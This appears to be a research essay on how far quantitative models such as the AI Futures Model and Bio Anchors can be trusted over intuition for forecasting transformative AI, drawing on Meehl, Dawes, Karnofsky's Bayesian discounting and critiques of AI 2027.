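That finding is probably the best argument for a model with guessed inputs. The imitation formula contains only the expert's opinions, but it applies them consistently. Forecasters might likewise do better by entering their guesses into a model than by combining them in their heads. The finding reflects less well on the experts, since formulas with random weights of the correct sign averaged 0.51.

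Later reviews support Meehl's conclusion. Grove and Meehl collected 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that formulas almost always matched or beat people. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and clearly better in a third to a half of studies. Kuncel (2013) reports that people collect information well but combine it poorly.

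### Why AI timelines are a harder case

The psychologists could tell that formulas did better because they had many cases and knew how each one had turned out. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can fit weights to past arrivals or count how often a model has been more accurate than the experts.

Dawes considered cases in which nobody can measure the outcome, such as success over a whole career. He would still add up the scores that probably point in the right direction. He also saw no reason why formulas should lose their advantage over longer periods, and remarked that critics had had 25 years to find a counterexample. But an admissions committee only needs to rank many applicants, whereas a forecaster needs a date, and knowing that more computing power brings that date closer is not enough to estimate it.

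Timeline models are also more sensitive to errors in their inputs than Dawes's formulas are. His formulas are sums, so a moderate error in one weight hardly changes the ranking of applicants. Timeline models contain exponential growth and feedback, and in the AI Futures Model, changing a single parameter set by judgment can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by two decades.

The AI Futures Project thinks that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. It points out that around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the brain's processing speed to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, a prediction that looks far better now than it did then. But Hans Moravec used the same approach to predict 2010, then revised the date to 2040. To judge the method, we would need a list of everyone who had used it, including people whose forecasts were forgotten because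 they failed.

Short-range questions offer a much better test. Researchers could take the dozens of forecasts of test scores, revenue and time horizons for particular dates and compare the forecasters with a trend line on each one. The rule for drawing the trend line would have to be fixed in advance, because in 2026 the recent trend in time horizons beat most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, while the older trend only matched the experts. This comparison would be the closest thing in the field to Meehl's research. It would show whether people should trust formulas to forecast AI a year ahead, but not whether those formulas work ten years ahead.

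### Whether a flawed model should guide decisions

Even if a model is no more accurate than its author's intuition, other people can review each of its parts separately, which they couldn't do with a panel's average opinion. *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the US National Academies reviewed the social cost of carbon and made separate recommendations on the damage functions, the climate science, the economic scenarios and the discounting.

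The physicist who writes under the name titotal could find the AI 2027 model's faults because its code was public. He concluded that the model was bad and that people should not base major decisions on it. He preferred plans that would still make sense if forecasts of AI turned out to be badly wrong.

Zvi's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* accepts many of the technical criticisms but rejects this conclusion. Zvi thinks titotal judged the model by the standards of physics, where researchers can wait for better evidence. People deciding whether to change jobs or pass a law can't wait, and if they ignore the model they will rely on some other view of the future. He adds that most other claims about AI's future would fail much faster under the same scrutiny, because their authors would soon have to admit they had made up the numbers.

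The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as evidence that warnings about AI need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Zvi replied that titotal's critique was the peer review. It came quickly, two months after the model. But titotal had meant to ignore *AI 2027* until its predictions failed, and changed his mind partly because a video about it had reached millions of people. A model that attracts less attention may never get such a careful reader. One of the main problems with Bio Anchors went unnoticed for more than five years, even though the model was famous in the field.

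On decisions, Zvi has the better argument, though it supports less than it may seem to. Suppose preparing for early AI gains someone 5 units if AI arrives early and costs them 1 unit if it arrives late. Preparing is worthwhile if

5 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

where p is the chance of early arrival. This holds whenever p is above 1/6, or about 17%. A model that can't tell 30% from 60% is still good enough for this decision, because both figures are well above the threshold. It is useless if the real choice is between 10% and 25%. Before asking whether a model is good enough, its users therefore need to know which errors would change what they do.

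titotal's preference for robust plans also has a counterpart in climate economics. *Robust decision making*, one of the approaches covered in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), looks for policies that do reasonably well under many different assumptions. Such policies may not exist for AI. Early arrival favours work that pays off at once and late arrival favours years of training, so a compromise between the two could be poor in either case.

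### Discounting a rough estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky gave a more mathematical reason to distrust calculations with guessed inputs. He was arguing against donors who chose charities by multiplying rough estimates. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5 stars. They treat the three reviews as weak evidence and assume the restaurant is probably closer to average than its score suggests. Karnofsky thinks we should treat rough calculations the same way.

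Suppose that before seeing a calculation, our belief about some quantity follows a bell curve. This is the prior. The calculation then gives an estimate whose error also follows a bell curve. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. The best combined estimate is an average in which each number is weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

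combined estimate = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

Karnofsky uses a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10.

| Standard deviation of the estimate's error | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

We can take a precise estimate almost literally and nearly ignore a very rough one. If the error is as large as the estimate, an estimate of X shrinks to X / (X² + 1), so an estimate of 10 counts as about 0.1 and an estimate of 1,000 as about 0.001. If claims that a donation does an astronomical amount of good rest on correspondingly vague evidence, then larger claims should persuade us less. This would undermine many of the longtermist calculations that multiply a tiny probability by a vast future population.

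In the comments, Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates but rejected the bell curve for cases like these. His objection seems right, because a bell curve makes a value 1,000 standard deviations from the mean practically impossible, which rules out the astronomical claim before anyone looks at the evidence. If the prior leaves a small but real chance of enormous values, the discount can be far smaller.

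The same formula applies to timelines. In an invented example, a forecaster's prior is a wait of 20 years, with a standard deviation of 10, and a model then gives a wait of 4 years. If the standard deviation of the model's error is 5 years, the combined estimate is

(20/100 + 4/25) / (1/100 + 1/25) = 7.2 years

If the timeline model's error is 20 years, the combined estimate is 16.8 years. Nobody has data on the size of that error, and this one judgement changes the answer by almost ten years. The prior is also a judgement. Another commenter, David Barry, worked through the example of a charity that appeared to save a life for $100. The prior for a typical charity of this kind is about $260 per life if the cost-effectiveness of most of them varies within a factor of ten, and about $4,500 if it varies within a factor of 10,000.

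Karnofsky recognised that people can rarely put reasonable numbers on either the prior or the error. He concluded that when a formula is too rough, it is better to state an intuition openly and let others argue with it. This need not contradict Dawes's advice, because Dawes compared people and formulas that had the same information, whereas Karnofsky argued that intuition can use a great deal of information that the formula leaves out. Whether to trust a model over its author therefore depends partly on how much the author knows that is not in the model.

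### Judgement after the calculation

Each published version of the AI Futures Model involves this choice. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, allowing for a possible shortage of training data and for undiscovered mistakes. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident it would exist from 2062 to 2085.

Unknown mistakes are a good reason to widen a forecast, but less clearly a reason to move it later, since they could have shifted it in either direction. Lifland could point out that the errors found in the previous model had mostly made it too fast. He could also use Karnofsky's argument, if he expected a later date without the model. These are reasonable grounds, but one earlier model is a small sample.

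In August 2026, Brendan Halstead got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, and almost 90% by January 2035. That felt too confident to him, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He would get roughly the same result by assuming a one in eight chance that something outside the model delays the Automated Coder beyond 2035. Stating the adjustment as this assumption lets other people dispute it.

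Halstead turned some of his other adjustments into rules of this kind. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, which would shorten a long takeoff. He therefore gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To allow for delays missing from the model, he gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months. The numbers are guesses, but they are now explicit and anyone can change them.

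Kokotajlo, by contrast, mostly followed the model in December 2025, even though he felt strongly that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away. He had some reason to trust that feeling, because an earlier forecast of his that had held up well was almost entirely intuitive. But he decided that his intuition was probably wrong, so he kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. In August 2026 he again accepted the model's result for the Automated Coder, except that he moved it one month earlier and was slightly more confident.

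Dawes complained that universities used formulas to screen applicants but judgement to make the final choice, and that a hospital had dropped a successful diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors. Researchers had checked those formulas against known outcomes, but nobody has checked the AI Futures Model in this way. Lifland and Halstead therefore had better reasons for overruling the model than the hospital had for dropping its formula.

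### Four tests

These arguments suggest four ways to tell whether a calculation does more than restate its author's opinion. New data should be able to change the output. Other people should be able to find errors in the calculation. The result should sometimes lead the author to believe something they would not otherwise have believed. Finally, people who build models independently should get similar answers.

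The table applies the tests to four forecasts. The informal estimate is the set of probabilities Karnofsky gave in 2021, including 50% by 2060. The decomposed estimate is Kokotajlo's simple calculation from coding uplift.

| Test | Karnofsky's probabilities | Uplift calculation | Bio Anchors | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can data change the output? | Only through his judgement | Yes | Partly | Yes for timelines, hardly for takeoff |
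| Can an error be located? | Seldom | Easily | Yes, but slowly | Yes, with effort |
| Does the result bind its author? | No | Partly | Weakly | Partly |
| Do independent modellers agree? | No | Untested | No | Partly |

Data can change an informal estimate, but nobody can calculate by how much. Karnofsky wrote that he could sympathise with anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 between 25% and 75%. No particular measurement would move him from one end of that range to the other. In the uplift calculation, by contrast, raising current uplift from 2x to 4x brings the date forward by eight months. Data on spending and algorithms also change the Bio Anchors forecast, but no experiment in 2020 could have determined the model's effective horizon length.

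Kokotajlo, who helped build the AI Futures Model, went further by stating in advance what would change his forecast. In December 2025 he wrote that he would expect earlier dates if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later ones if it only doubled. He expected little evidence about takeoff within a year, and thought that disagreements about how to model it mattered more than the parameter values. Pindyck's complaint that we don't know the right equations therefore still applies to takeoff.

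An error in a short calculation is easy to find because there are few places to look. Larger models can include more of what matters, but their errors are harder to find. The AI Futures Model team did not notice that the model's predecessor left out diminishing returns until they were building the replacement. A critic can question the general reasoning behind Karnofsky's estimate, such as his argument that computing power will be abundant by 2060, but nobody can show that the estimate should have been 40%.

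An informal estimate can't constrain its author, because there is no separate result that could conflict with the author's judgment. Kokotajlo is the clearest case of an author changing his mind because of his model, which he deferred to in December 2025. Lifland and Halstead used the same model but gave it less weight. The uplift calculation constrained Kokotajlo to some extent, because he says he guessed the inputs before working out the date. Cotra's model constrained her only weakly, since she considered medians across a 40-year range plausible.

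A drawback of this test is that someone who always accepts a model's output will also accept its errors, as a user of the old AI 2027 model would have. Being bound by a model's output is useful only if the model has already done fairly well on the other tests. Otherwise the author may do better to follow Karnofsky's approach and state an intuition while admitting that it is one.

None of the four forecasts has clear support from independent modellers. Superforecasters were far more sceptical than Karnofsky, though they used a stricter definition, and using their inputs in Bio Anchors moved its median by 40 years. GATE and the updated version of Davidson's model give dates close to those of the AI Futures Model, as does Thomas Kwa's small model. But the first two use the same computing requirements as Bio Anchors, and Kwa's uses the same projection of computing power as the AI Futures Model.

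Shared inputs make agreement much less informative. If several estimates are equally noisy, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, averaging n estimates multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

If three estimates have equal variance and independent errors, their average has 1/3 the variance of a single estimate. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.8, the fraction is 0.87, so the average is barely better than one estimate. Nobody knows the value of ρ for AI forecasts, but it is probably high among people who read the same reports and rely on the same measurements from METR. To lower it, several teams would have to choose their equations and inputs without seeing one another's work, then publish their results at the same time. No one has yet done this for transformative AI.
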